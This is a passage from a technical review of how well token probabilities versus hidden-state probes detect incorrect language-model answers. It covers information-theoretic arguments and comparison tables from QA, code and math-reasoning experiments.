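Each difference is a linear equation in the coordinates of $u$. In the toy vocabulary, the logprobs are −0.35 for "Canberra", −1.35 for "Sydney" and −3.35 for "Melbourne". If $u$ has two coordinates and the corresponding rows of $W$ are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 0), subtracting Melbourne's logprob from the other two gives $u_2 = 3$ and $-u_1 + u_2 = 2$, so $u = (1, 3)$. Multiplying $u$ by $W$ returns the original logits of 5, 4 and 2. Someone who knows the output matrix can therefore recover the logits' common level, which can't be determined from the probabilities alone.

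Real models have far more tokens in their vocabulary than coordinates in their hidden state. According to Nazir and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens and an estimated hidden size of about 4,600, so about 4,600 logprobs would be enough. The method loses information if some of the equations are redundant. The researchers got better results with a random set of tokens that contained 100 more than the minimum.

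An outsider who doesn't know $W$ can't solve for $u$, but the logprob differences equal $u$ multiplied by a fixed matrix. If that matrix is invertible, a linear probe can compensate for it with different weights. A logistic regression on a few thousand well-chosen logprobs could then produce any score that a logistic regression on $u$ could.

Most of the information is therefore lost elsewhere. A mean logprob or an entropy reduces thousands of numbers to one, and top-k truncation discards almost all of the token probabilities. Even the complete distribution gives no simple access to the middle layers, where many probes work best, or to the hidden states at other positions.

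### The text already determines the hidden states

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position. If the weights are fixed, running the model on the same question and answer always gives the same hidden states, apart from rounding. Chance affects which tokens the model generates, but not the hidden states computed from those tokens.

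This matters for Shannon's mutual information $I(A;B)$, the standard measure of how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. It assumes a reasoner with unlimited computing power. Let $T$ be the text of the question and answer, let $H$ be the hidden states, and let $R$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because $T$ determines $H$,

$$I(T, H;\, R) = I(T;\, R)$$

Neither hidden states nor probabilities add information, in Shannon's sense, to the text. In the Australian example, a reader who knows the capital can tell from the word "Sydney" that the answer is wrong.

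The hidden states don't lose any of the text's information either. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different texts almost surely produce different hidden states at their last tokens. They treat the squared distance between the two hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the two hidden states differ. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of being in that set. They also show that training by gradient descent doesn't move the weights into it.

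In billions of comparisons on six models, no two texts had the same hidden state. An algorithm with access to the hidden states at every position can reconstruct the text one token at a time, by trying vocabulary tokens until one produces the hidden state observed at that position.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof from the last hidden state to the complete next-token distribution. Both proofs treat weights as exact real numbers, but computers round them. Ignoring rounding, the text, the last hidden state and the complete distribution after the last token all contain the same Shannon information about whether the answer is right, so Shannon information can't explain why one of them would work better than another.

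The information can be hard to extract. Nazir and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct prompts from one complete probability distribution output by Llama 2 Chat, and it recovered 24% of them exactly.

### Information that a simple classifier can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a similar problem in cryptography. An encrypted message can have as much Shannon information about an opponent's plans as the decrypted one, but it is useless to a reader who can't break the code. They propose a measure that depends on what the reader can compute. It starts with a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions. For a signal $X$, it compares the best allowed prediction of $R$ with and without $X$:

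$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(R \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log f[X](R)\bigr], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to R) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(R \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(R \mid X)$$

Here $f[X](R)$ is the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome, so $H_{\mathcal{V}}(R \mid X)$ is the lowest average log loss that any allowed predictor can achieve. $\varnothing$ means the predictor gets no signal. The difference, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$, is the usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information. If the family includes every possible function, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ equals Shannon's mutual information.

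Suppose an answer is right exactly when two yes-or-no features of the text agree, and all four combinations of the features are equally common. Together the features have 1 bit of Shannon information about correctness. But a logistic regression on the two features can't achieve a lower log loss than always predicting 0.5, so they have 0 bits of usable information for that classifier. If one layer of the model computes a third number that is 1 when the features agree and 0 when they don't, that number has 1 bit of usable information for a logistic regression. The layer adds no Shannon information, but it computes whether the features agree, which a logistic regression on the two features can't do.

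This is the main theoretical reason to expect hidden states to help, but it doesn't guarantee that they will beat probabilities. Entropy, for example, is a nonlinear function of $u$. A linear probe on $u$ may be unable to reproduce it, while a classifier that receives entropy as a feature can use it immediately. With simple classifiers, then, either signal can have usable information that the other lacks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure, for what one signal adds beyond another. With $P$ as the probability features and $H$ as the hidden-state features, it is

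$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(R \mid P) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(R \mid P, H)$$

or how much the best achievable log loss falls when a classifier that already has the probability features also gets the hidden states.

These definitions assume that the best predictor in the family can be found, which takes data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from $N$ examples. The error typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the bound is looser for more complex families. A probe with thousands of inputs therefore usually needs more labeled answers than a classifier with four probability features. With few labels, the probe may do worse even if the hidden states have more usable information.

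### When a single score would be enough

Liu and colleagues give a different argument for using hidden states, which starts from a case where they would be redundant. Suppose a model takes in features $X$, outputs a score $q$ for the chance that an answer is right, and trains on cross-entropy, the same loss that a logistic-regression probe minimizes. With $r$ as the value of $R$, the loss for one answer is

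$$\ell(r, q) = -\bigl[r \log q + (1-r)\log(1-q)\bigr]$$

(Their paper prints the formula without the minus sign, so minimizing it as printed would reward confident mistakes.) Their Proposition 4.1 says that the function with the lowest expected loss is the true probability $f^*(X) = P(R = 1 \mid X)$, and that

$$R \perp X \mid f^*(X)$$

Once the score is known, nothing else in $X$ helps predict whether the answer is right. For example, 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are right, whether they concern geography or arithmetic. If the geography answers were right more often, the ideal function would have given them a higher score. The result assumes unlimited data and no restriction on which function can be chosen, but it explains why methods for recalibrating ordinary classifiers usually need only the classifier's score.

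Language models also train on cross-entropy, but their target is the next token of the training text. For a perfect language model, the same reasoning would make the rest of the context redundant for predicting the next token, but not for predicting whether an answer is right. For example, the model could split its probability evenly between "Canberra" and "It's" in one case, and between "Canberra" and "Sydney" in another. The two distributions have the same entropy, but only the second includes a wrong answer.

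Liu and colleagues try to make this precise in Corollary 4.2, but their condition, as stated, is too weak. The corollary says that if the best score under a loss sometimes differs from $f^*$, then for some distribution of the data, $X$ still helps to predict $R$ after the score is known. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy applied to $q^2$ instead of $q$. The best score is then $\sqrt{f^*}$, which differs from $f^*$ for every probability strictly between 0 and 1. But squaring the score gives back the true probability, so for any distribution, $X$ doesn't help to predict $R$ once the score is known.

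A gap can exist only if answers with different chances of being right get the same score. The absolute error $|r - q|$ has this effect because its best score is 1 whenever the chance is above 0.5. An answer with a 60% chance and one with a 90% chance therefore get the same score, and other features can separate them. Even for such a loss, the corollary proves only that some distribution has a gap, not that any real language model has one or how large it would be.

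If hidden states help because of the mismatch between predicting text and judging correctness, they should help least on multiple-choice questions, where the next token is the answer and has only one acceptable wording. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, they helped about as much on multiple choice as on trivia. Real models are not perfect predictors of text, and their output probabilities may also fail to reflect information present in earlier layers.

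### Two reasons for a flat distribution

One proposed source of the gap is that a distribution can be flat either because the model knows many acceptable continuations or because it doesn't know the right one. Ma and colleagues illustrate this ambiguity with presidents' names.

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tested whether hidden states can show if a model is uncertain because it lacks knowledge or because the text has many natural continuations. For example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one natural continuation (Sweden), while "Vänern is" has many. Nobody knows the true distribution of continuations for ordinary text, so they used a larger model's predictions instead. When a small model was uncertain about the next token and the large one was confident, they treated the small model's uncertainty as missing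 knowledge. When both were uncertain, they treated it as mostly a feature of the text.

Their small model was LLaMA 7B, and the text came from Wikipedia articles created after its training data ended. They kept only tokens where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, which is the uncertainty of an even choice among four to eight tokens. From these, they selected tokens where the large model's entropy was either below 0.2 bits or within 0.1 bits of the small model's. They balanced the two groups and matched them on the preceding token, because some tokens, such as a period, leave any model uncertain about what follows. They then trained linear probes on the small model's hidden states to predict which group a token belonged to. The table gives the results with the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA as the large model.

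| Method | Test text | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's entropy | Wikipedia | 0.54 |
| Entropy after retraining the small model's output layer to imitate the large model | Wikipedia | 0.63 |
| Linear probe on the last layer | Wikipedia | 0.90 |
| Linear probe on a middle layer | Wikipedia | 0.94 |
| The same middle-layer probe | Computer code | 0.82 |

Entropy performs near chance by design, because the narrow band removes most of its variation. In unfiltered text, the two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so entropy would do much better. The experiment shows that hidden states can separate cases that entropy can't, but it doesn't measure how much they would add in ordinary use.

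Apart from the vector's length, the complete distribution preserves the last hidden state in a form that a linear classifier can use. So a classifier with all the logprobs at that position could probably get close to the last layer's 0.90 without access to the hidden states, and most of what entropy misses here is lost by reducing the distribution to one number. A plausible reason is that entropy ignores which tokens are competing. A choice among several years or surnames usually means the model is missing a fact, while a choice among "a", "the" and "one" usually doesn't. The middle layer's additional 0.04 is a better estimate of what the complete distribution leaves out, at least for a linear classifier.

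The task was also easier than a real one because it left out tokens on which the large model was moderately uncertain. Without these tokens, a middle-layer probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 with labels from the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. When Ahdritz and colleagues included them and split the groups at 1 bit, the AUROC fell to 0.83, compared with 0.58 for entropy.

The labels are also imperfect, because a large model can be uncertain when it too lacks the knowledge, or confident because it has memorized the passage. It can also be confident and wrong, so an AUROC of 0.94 here does not measure error detection. Ahdritz and colleagues tried to avoid the large model by using Wikidata to build questions with either one or many correct answers, but they could not produce a diverse enough set.

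They also tested a method that needs no hidden states. For each of the small model's most likely next tokens, it completes a copy of the prompt with that token and puts the copy before the original prompt as a hint. The model should copy the hint if it lacks the fact, but stay uncertain if many continuations are acceptable. The score is the lowest entropy after any of the hints. For LLaMA 7B with labels from the 30-billion-parameter model, this method had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the original entropy. On Pythia, another open model family, it did no better than the original entropy. So extra runs of a model can recover some of the distinction from probabilities alone, but much less than a probe does, and not for every model.

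### Recovering logprobs from hidden states

If hidden states contain the information in token probabilities, a simple regression should be able to recover logprobs from them. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The paper used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict a sentence's mean logprob from the hidden state at its last token. On new datasets, the regression explained between 51% and 68% of the variance. It explained between 55% and 73% when predicting the mean logprob of the tokens so far from the hidden state at each token.

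A probe on the last token's hidden state recovers much of the mean logprob, but not all of it. This is unsurprising, because that hidden state determines the probabilities for the next token, while the mean logprob depends on the probabilities at all the earlier positions. Predicting the next token does not directly require a running average of those. Adding the mean logprob as a separate feature could therefore still help.

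Wang and colleagues trained linear probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 50,000 ordinary sentences and copies that they damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probes beat mean logprob on three English grammar benchmarks and on most tests in other languages, even though they were trained only on English. On Swedish sentences, the probe for Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for mean logprob. Adding mean logprob as an input to the English probes didn't consistently improve their performance across models or datasets.

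A grammatical sentence can still be false. Mean logprob did better than the probes on sentences that were all grammatical but differed in how plausible their meaning was, a task closer to judging answers. The same hidden states contained much of the information in the logprob, but the probes had learned weights for grammar and made little use of it.

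## Comparisons on the kind of data the detectors were trained on

The fairest way to compare token probabilities and hidden states is to score the same answers with both. Researchers usually collect a model's answers to one set of questions, train a detector on some of them and test it on the rest. This favors trained detectors, because they can learn quirks of the dataset that other data lack. The results therefore show what hidden states add when a detector is tested on the kind of data it was trained on.

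### Adding hidden states to probability features

Liu and colleagues ran an early systematic comparison with three open models, Google's Gemma-7B and Meta's LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They used four tasks: trivia questions answered from memory (TriviaQA), questions about a supplied passage (CoQA), French-to-English translation (WMT-14), and multiple-choice questions (MMLU). For each model and task, they trained one random forest on probability features alone and another on the same features plus hidden states from the middle layer. The table gives the AUROC of both forests and of the best untrained probability score, such as mean logprob or average entropy.

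| Task | Model | Best untrained score | Forest on probability features | Forest with hidden states added | Gain from hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Gemma-7B | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.882 | 0.016 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA2-7B | 0.773 | 0.811 | 0.897 | 0.086 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA3-8B | 0.853 | 0.861 | 0.874 | 0.013 |
| CoQA | Gemma-7B | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.762 | 0.025 |
| CoQA | LLaMA2-7B | 0.603 | 0.667 | 0.807 | 0.140 |
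| CoQA | LLaMA3-8B | 0.716 | 0.737 | 0.769 | 0.032 |
| WMT-14 | Gemma-7B | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.855 | 0.026 |
| WMT-14 | LLaMA2-7B | 0.712 | 0.724 | 0.779 | 0.055 |
| WMT-14 | LLaMA3-8B | 0.729 | 0.724 | 0.745 | 0.021 |
| MMLU | Gemma-7B | 0.742 | 0.776 | 0.833 | 0.057 |
| MMLU | LLaMA2-7B | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.719 | 0.021 |
| MMLU | LLaMA3-8B | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.830 | 0.037 |

Hidden states raised the AUROC in all 12 cases. The median gain was 0.029.

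The table has no error bars. An AUROC near 0.8 measured on 1,200 answers, about the size of the MMLU test set, has a standard error of roughly 0.013 if half the answers are right. The smallest gains could therefore be noise individually, although noise alone is unlikely to have produced 12 gains and no losses. Part of the improvement may also come from the larger forests used with hidden states. They had 150 trees up to eight levels deep, while the forests without hidden states had 100 trees up to four levels deep. A deeper forest might also have improved detection using the probability features alone.

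On the three free-text tasks, LLaMA2-7B had by far the largest gains. On CoQA its best untrained score was 0.603, not far above chance, and hidden states added 0.140. The labels may explain some of this, because Liu and colleagues graded free text by word overlap, so a forest that uses hidden states may partly be detecting long answers. Two results fit this explanation. A forest that used Gemma-7B's hidden states for LLaMA2-7B's CoQA answers did better (0.848), so the signal was not specific to the model that wrote them. And on MMLU, where every answer is one letter and the labels are exact, LLaMA2-7B had the smallest gain of the three models. The MMLU gains of 0.021 to 0.057 are therefore the cleanest evidence in the table that hidden states add something.

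Training helps even without hidden states. A forest trained on probability features changed the AUROC by between −0.005 and 0.064 compared with the best untrained score, with a median of 0.012. This comparison favors the untrained scores, because it picks the best one in each row after the results are known. A user has to choose in advance, and no score does well everywhere. For Gemma-7B's translations, average entropy reached 0.811 and mean logprob only 0.589, but for the same model on CoQA, average entropy tied for last among the four probability scores. On the nine free-text combinations, switching from mean logprob to a forest trained on probability features would give a median gain of 0.039. Adding hidden states to that forest brings a further median gain of 0.026, so a user with logprobs and labels but no hidden states can still get a large part of the available improvement.

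The benefit for calibration was less consistent. Liu and colleagues measured it on the free-text tasks after histogram binning, which replaces each score with the share of right answers among those scored in the same range. Adding hidden states lowered the log loss in all nine cases. It lowered the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in six. It lowered the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), in only five.

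### One detector for each signal

The forests with hidden states also had the probability features, so they don't show how well hidden states work alone. *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (2023) separates the signals by training one classifier on the softmax probabilities at the first token of the answer, another on the attention scores there, and a third on the activations of the model's fully connected layers. All three are neural networks with a single layer of 256 units, and no signal has the advantage of a stronger classifier or more labels. The probability classifier receives the probabilities themselves instead of a summary such as entropy. In theory, these probabilities should preserve most of what the last hidden state contains. In preliminary experiments, using all the answer's tokens instead of the first did not meaningfully improve the results.

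Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027) make a broader but less evenly matched comparison in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*. They asked eight open models to answer questions in one brief but complete sentence, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the answers were correct. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and Natural Questions (real search queries). Their probe, which they call embedding regression, is a simple classifier trained on the final layer's hidden state. In each cell of the table, the first number is the AUROC of the best of five untrained token-probability scores, and the second is the probe's.

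| Model | TriviaQA | SQuAD | BioASQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7b | 0.753 / 0.760 | 0.625 / 0.646 | 0.705 / 0.708 | 0.628 / 0.578 |
| Falcon-7b-instruct | 0.708 / 0.728 | 0.584 / 0.606 | 0.660 / 0.661 | 0.666 / 0.684 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.591 / 0.653 | 0.579 / 0.610 | 0.619 / 0.586 | 0.563 / 0.591 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 0.610 / 0.730 | 0.536 / 0.653 | 0.578 / 0.637 | 0.584 / 0.622 |
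| Mistral-7B | 0.812 / 0.738 | 0.625 / 0.638 | 0.742 / 0.599 | 0.656 / 0.609 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.557 / 0.791 | 0.590 / 0.568 | 0.660 / 0.680 | 0.610 / 0.610 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.774 / 0.865 | 0.614 / 0.676 | 0.580 / 0.694 | 0.633 / 0.707 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.633 / 0.790 | 0.574 / 0.666 | 0.616 / 0.669 | 0.614 / 0.719 |

The probe did better than probabilities in 25 of the 32 cases, tied in one and did worse in six. Its median lead was 0.025. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, around ±0.05, and the two methods' intervals are separate in only six cases. The probe did better in five of those, including Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and probabilities did better in one, Mistral-7B on BioASQ.

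The probe was trained on correctness labels, while the probability scores used none. In Liu and colleagues' free-text experiments, using labels by itself improved detection by about as much as the probe's median lead here, so labels could explain the whole lead in a typical case. That explanation is less convincing for leads above 0.1, such as Qwen3-32B's 0.157 on TriviaQA. A probe on a middle layer might also have done better than this one.

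Neither signal performed best in these experiments. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe in 31 of the 32 cases. Dong and colleagues' own method, Logical Graph Uncertainty, refines semantic entropy by checking which of the sampled answers imply or contradict each other. For example, "in 1926" implies "in the 1920s", so giving both answers doesn't necessarily indicate uncertainty. For Qwen3-32B on Natural Questions, the AUROC was 0.614 for the best probability score, 0.719 for the probe, 0.748 for semantic entropy and 0.796 for Logical Graph Uncertainty. The two sampling methods don't need the model's hidden states, but they require several sampled answers per question.

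### Hidden states and computer code

Code is a good test for probes because unit tests provide fairly reliable labels. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) tested four recent open models on LiveCodeBench, which contains algorithmic problems, and BigCodeBench, whose tasks use software libraries. Each model wrote more than 10,000 programs per benchmark, several for each problem. Programs for the same problem all went into either the training data or the test data. The classifier read the final layer's hidden state at one token. It was XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The table gives AUROCs for the first token of the response and for the best of four token positions. The BigCodeBench column is for the version with short instructions.

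| Model | LiveCodeBench, first token | LiveCodeBench, best token | BigCodeBench, best token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.863 | 0.903 | 0.684 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.780 | 0.861 | 0.653 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.798 | 0.891 | 0.641 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct (32B) | 0.817 | 0.854 | 0.731 |

The first token comes before any code, so its hidden state can reflect how hard the problem is but not the details of the program the model goes on to write. A probe on that hidden state still reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86 on LiveCodeBench, which fits Di Cicco's result of 0.88 from the prompt alone. Reading a later token raised the AUROC by only 0.04 to 0.09. A probe with a high AUROC may therefore be much better at spotting hard problems than at choosing the best of several programs for one problem.

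More elaborate detectors did not help. A recurrent network that read the hidden states of all the code tokens did worse than a detector using the best single token for all four models on LiveCodeBench, by 0.01 to 0.11. Neural networks and decision trees performed about equally well on single tokens. Klassert cites a similar result from *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, where going from one layer to eight raised a classifier's AUROC only from 0.71 to 0.72. The highest AUROC that Klassert cites from that paper is 0.81, below the 0.90 for Qwen3-Coder, but the models and tasks differ too much to compare the detectors by these figures.

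Klassert deliberately left out detectors based on token probabilities, so the thesis does not directly compare them with hidden states on code. The nearest comparison uses CALIBRI, a published collection of Qwen3-Coder's answers to LiveCodeBench problems. The probe had a Brier skill score of 0.589, meaning that its squared error was 58.9% lower than that of always predicting the average success rate. The best of six recalibration methods from an earlier paper, which Klassert classes as work based on output probabilities, scored 0.468. The probe's predictions were also right more often, at 85.3% against 82.7% for the most accurate of the six. But those methods adjust an existing confidence score, whereas the probe is a new detector that can draw on thousands of numbers, so the difference in scores reflects the method as well as the signal.

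### Long mathematical reasoning

Token probabilities are easiest to use when a few tokens contain the whole answer. In a long written solution, most tokens continue a sentence or copy an earlier expression, and the model gives them probabilities close to 1. If ten crucial tokens had a probability of 0.4 and the other 990 had 0.95, the mean would fall only from 0.95 to 0.9445.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, tested token-probability scores on solutions of up to 8,192 tokens from eight open models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The mathematics problems came from MATH-500 and three contests, AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.738 for length-normalized probability, 0.727 for mean token probability and 0.732 for an entropy score. The probabilities ranked the solutions fairly well, but their calibration was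 very poor, with expected calibration errors between 0.327 and 0.424.

Those calibration figures come from samples that Li and colleagues balanced to be half right and half wrong, so they don't match what a user would see. For Qwen2.5-7B, the mean token probability had a calibration error of 0.453 on MATH-500 and 0.444 on AIME25, which implies an average confidence of about 0.95 on both, even though AIME25 is far harder. The model solved 76% of the MATH-500 problems and 9% of the AIME25 problems. On the natural mix of right and wrong solutions, its confidence would therefore be too high by roughly 0.19 on MATH-500 and 0.85 on AIME25.

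The length-normalized probability ranked solutions better on the harder benchmark, with an average AUROC of 0.809 on AIME25 and 0.685 on MATH-500. Li and colleagues sampled 64 solutions for each AIME25 problem, and the few correct ones probably came mostly from the easiest problems. This may explain the difference, because a score could then do well by telling easy problems from hard ones.

An earlier method, Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain, tries to fix the calibration by multiplying only the probabilities of tokens that the final answer depends on. Li and colleagues kept its selection of tokens but replaced all their probabilities with one constant, and calibration generally improved. The number of selected tokens seemed to matter more than their probabilities. They therefore developed Divergent Token Confidence, which runs a second, smaller model from the same family on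 the solution and counts the positions where the two models' next-token distributions differ by more than a threshold. Confidence starts at 0.95 and drops by 0.09 for each such token, but never falls below 0.05. This lowered the average calibration error to 0.130, with an AUROC of 0.753. A variant raises the mean token probability to a power equal to the count plus four. With a mean of 0.93, the confidence is 0.75 if there are no divergent tokens and 0.36 if there are ten. The variant had an AUROC of 0.808 and a calibration error of 0.132.

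The method can also score solutions from a model whose probabilities are hidden, by running two other models on them. Li and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to four contest benchmarks, using two small Qwen2.5 models. DeepSeek's stated confidence ranked its solutions well, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87, but had calibration errors of about 0.40. Combining it with the count of divergent tokens reduced those errors to 0.04 to 0.11 and left the AUROCs nearly unchanged.

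These experiments also tested a process reward model, a separate language model trained to grade each step of a solution. It reads only the text, and its average AUROC was 0.904 in the tests on the eight open models. The solutions therefore contained much more usable evidence of errors than the probability scores captured. None of the experiments included a probe on the model's own hidden states, so they don't show whether one would find as much of that evidence.

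### What makes the gap large or small

The comparison depends heavily on the form of the answer. On TriviaQA, mean logprob had an AUROC of 0.851 for LLaMA3-8B in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 0.557 in Dong and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt and got mostly single words or short phrases. Dong and colleagues asked for complete sentences, in which many token probabilities reflect the choice of wording. The two teams also graded answers differently, so wording may not explain the whole difference. But the results for semantic entropy, which is designed to ignore wording, also suggest that wording matters. It did worse than the best probability score in all nine of Liu and colleagues' free-text cases and better in all 32 of Dong and colleagues' cases. A hidden-state detector can therefore look nearly redundant or far better on the same model and dataset.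 Adding hidden states gained 0.013 in Liu and colleagues' setting, while the probe alone led by 0.234 in Dong and colleagues'.

The probe's lead may also depend on whether the model was trained as an assistant. Five of the eight models in Dong and colleagues' table were, and for these the probe beat the best probability score in 19 of 20 cases, with a median lead of 0.06. For the other three (Falcon-7b, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B), it did so in only 6 of 12 cases, with a median lead close to zero. This pattern is plausible, since assistant training can distort token probabilities, as Kadavath and colleagues found in their quick experiment. It would matter in practice because the chat models that companies sell through APIs have had this training. But the evidence is thin. The two groups contain different model families, and in the only matched pair, Falcon-7b and Falcon-7b-instruct, the median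 lead rose only from 0.005 to 0.019.

How well hidden states signal a wrong answer depends on the task, even with the same model and classifier. Qwen3-Coder's probe had an AUROC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench and 0.68 on BigCodeBench. Klassert suggests that BigCodeBench's library tasks are harder to judge because their short instructions leave many assumptions unstated.

All the hidden-state detectors with good results here were trained on correctness labels. Scores that use hidden states without such labels have performed worse, as Vazhentsev and colleagues found for early versions of the Mahalanobis distance.

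## Experiments that add hidden states to everything visible in the output

A probe can have a high AUROC without adding any information to the answer's text and token probabilities. Suppose a model's mistakes about capitals nearly all come from naming the largest city, such as Sydney as Australia's capital. A probe on the hidden state at "Sydney" could learn to flag such answers, but so could a classifier that uses the word itself. A user with the text would then gain nothing from access to the hidden states, however good the probe was.

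To measure the loss, researchers can train one detector on everything visible in the output and another on the same information plus hidden states. With $S$ as the output information and $H$ as the hidden states, the gain is

$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S + H) - \text{AUROC}(S)$$

This is a practical counterpart of conditional usable information, with AUROC in place of log loss. Liu and colleagues measured a gain of this kind with their forests, but their baseline contained only probability features. If a probe is weaker than the baseline, its AUROC tells us very little about how much it would add. For example, adding a probe with an AUROC of 0.94 to a baseline at 0.99 could raise the combined AUROC by anywhere from 0 to 0.01, and with limited training data it could even lower it.

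### A baseline with five kinds of output information

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a much broader baseline. They gave two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two cybersecurity tasks. In open recall, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its identifier, such as CWE-79, from one of two public catalogs. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness was not counted as wrong. The other task consisted of multiple-choice questions with four options each.

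They sorted the output information into five blocks, one of which covers the prompt. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen when each block is used alone.

| Block | Contents | Open recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer identity | The identifiers, or the chosen letter | 0.983 | 0.488 |
| Surface form | Length, layout and similar features | 0.666 | 0.533 |
| Text | The whole answer, or the text of the chosen option | 0.929 | 0.530 |
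| Probability and sampling signals | Logprobs, entropy, agreement among repeated answers | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Prompt | The question, with any options | 0.646 | 0.578 |
| All five combined | | 0.989 | 0.820 |

Two-level stacking combines the blocks. First, a separate logistic regression for each block gives every answer a score. A second-level logistic regression then weighs the five scores. It learns its weights from scores for answers that the first-level classifiers hadn't trained on, because otherwise it would overweight whichever block overfits most. The detector with hidden states adds a sixth score, from a linear probe on a layer about 70% of the way through the model. The other five scores and the data splits are identical in both detectors, so any difference in AUROC comes from the probe.

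| Task | Model | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain | Share of remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open recall | Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Open recall | Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Multiple choice | Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 16% |
| Multiple choice | Llama | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 24% |
| Multiple choice, full response in baseline | Qwen | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 | 0.0277 | 16% |
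| Multiple choice, full response in baseline | Llama | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 | 17% |

The 95% confidence intervals of the gains in the first four rows exclude zero. The probes alone did better on open recall than on multiple choice, but adding them to the baseline helped far less on open recall. Whether an identifier exists depends only on the identifier, so a classifier that reads it can score close to 1.0 without hidden states. Qwen's baseline was 0.9889, so even a perfect detector could gain only 0.0111. The last column divides each gain by the baseline's distance from 1.0, and by that measure the two tasks look much more alike.

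The bottom two rows show how an incomplete baseline can inflate the apparent gain from hidden states. Qwen usually answered a multiple-choice question with a single letter, but Llama wrote an explanation, with a median length of 886 characters. The original text block contained only the chosen option. Adding the full response raised Llama's baseline score by 0.022 and hardly changed the score of the detector that also used hidden states, so the gain fell by about a third. The text classifier only counted words and short character sequences, and a better one might have reduced the gain further.

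Some of the recall baseline's 0.989 may come from memory, because the same invented identifier can appear in both the training and the test data. Li, Ma and Wang planned a split without shared identifiers, but shared prompts and identifiers linked 99.2% of Qwen's answers into a single group. They also divided the identifiers into five sets and tested on each in turn, using labels and hidden states for the identifiers in that set only. The baseline fell to 0.809, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.838, a gain of 0.029. They treat this as a different prediction task, not an estimate for unseen identifiers, but it suggests that the tiny gain in the main experiment is partly due to how often identifiers recur.

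### Why a weaker baseline makes the gain look larger

When Li, Ma and Wang removed the probability and sampling signals from both detectors, the AUROC gain from adding hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257 on Qwen's multiple-choice answers. The gain rose because the baseline fell from 0.820 to 0.568, hardly better than guessing, while the detector with hidden states fell only from 0.849 to 0.825. Hidden states contain much of the same information as the removed signals, so they could replace most of it. Llama showed the same pattern. Its gain was 0.222, and the detector with hidden states fell from 0.806 to 0.782.

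A researcher can therefore make hidden states look more valuable by leaving logprobs out of the comparison. How much an API customer loses without hidden states depends on which other signals are missing. The loss was about 0.03 for Qwen when the baseline had every output signal. For a customer who gets only text, 0.257 is probably too high, because the experiment also removed agreement among repeated answers, which can be measured without probabilities. It didn't remove logprobs and repeated sampling separately.

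The full baseline also uses more information than many customers would have. It uses six answers per question, and for multiple choice it includes the entropy over the whole vocabulary, which top-k logprobs can only approximate. A customer with one answer and a few logprobs might lose more than 0.03 by not having hidden states.

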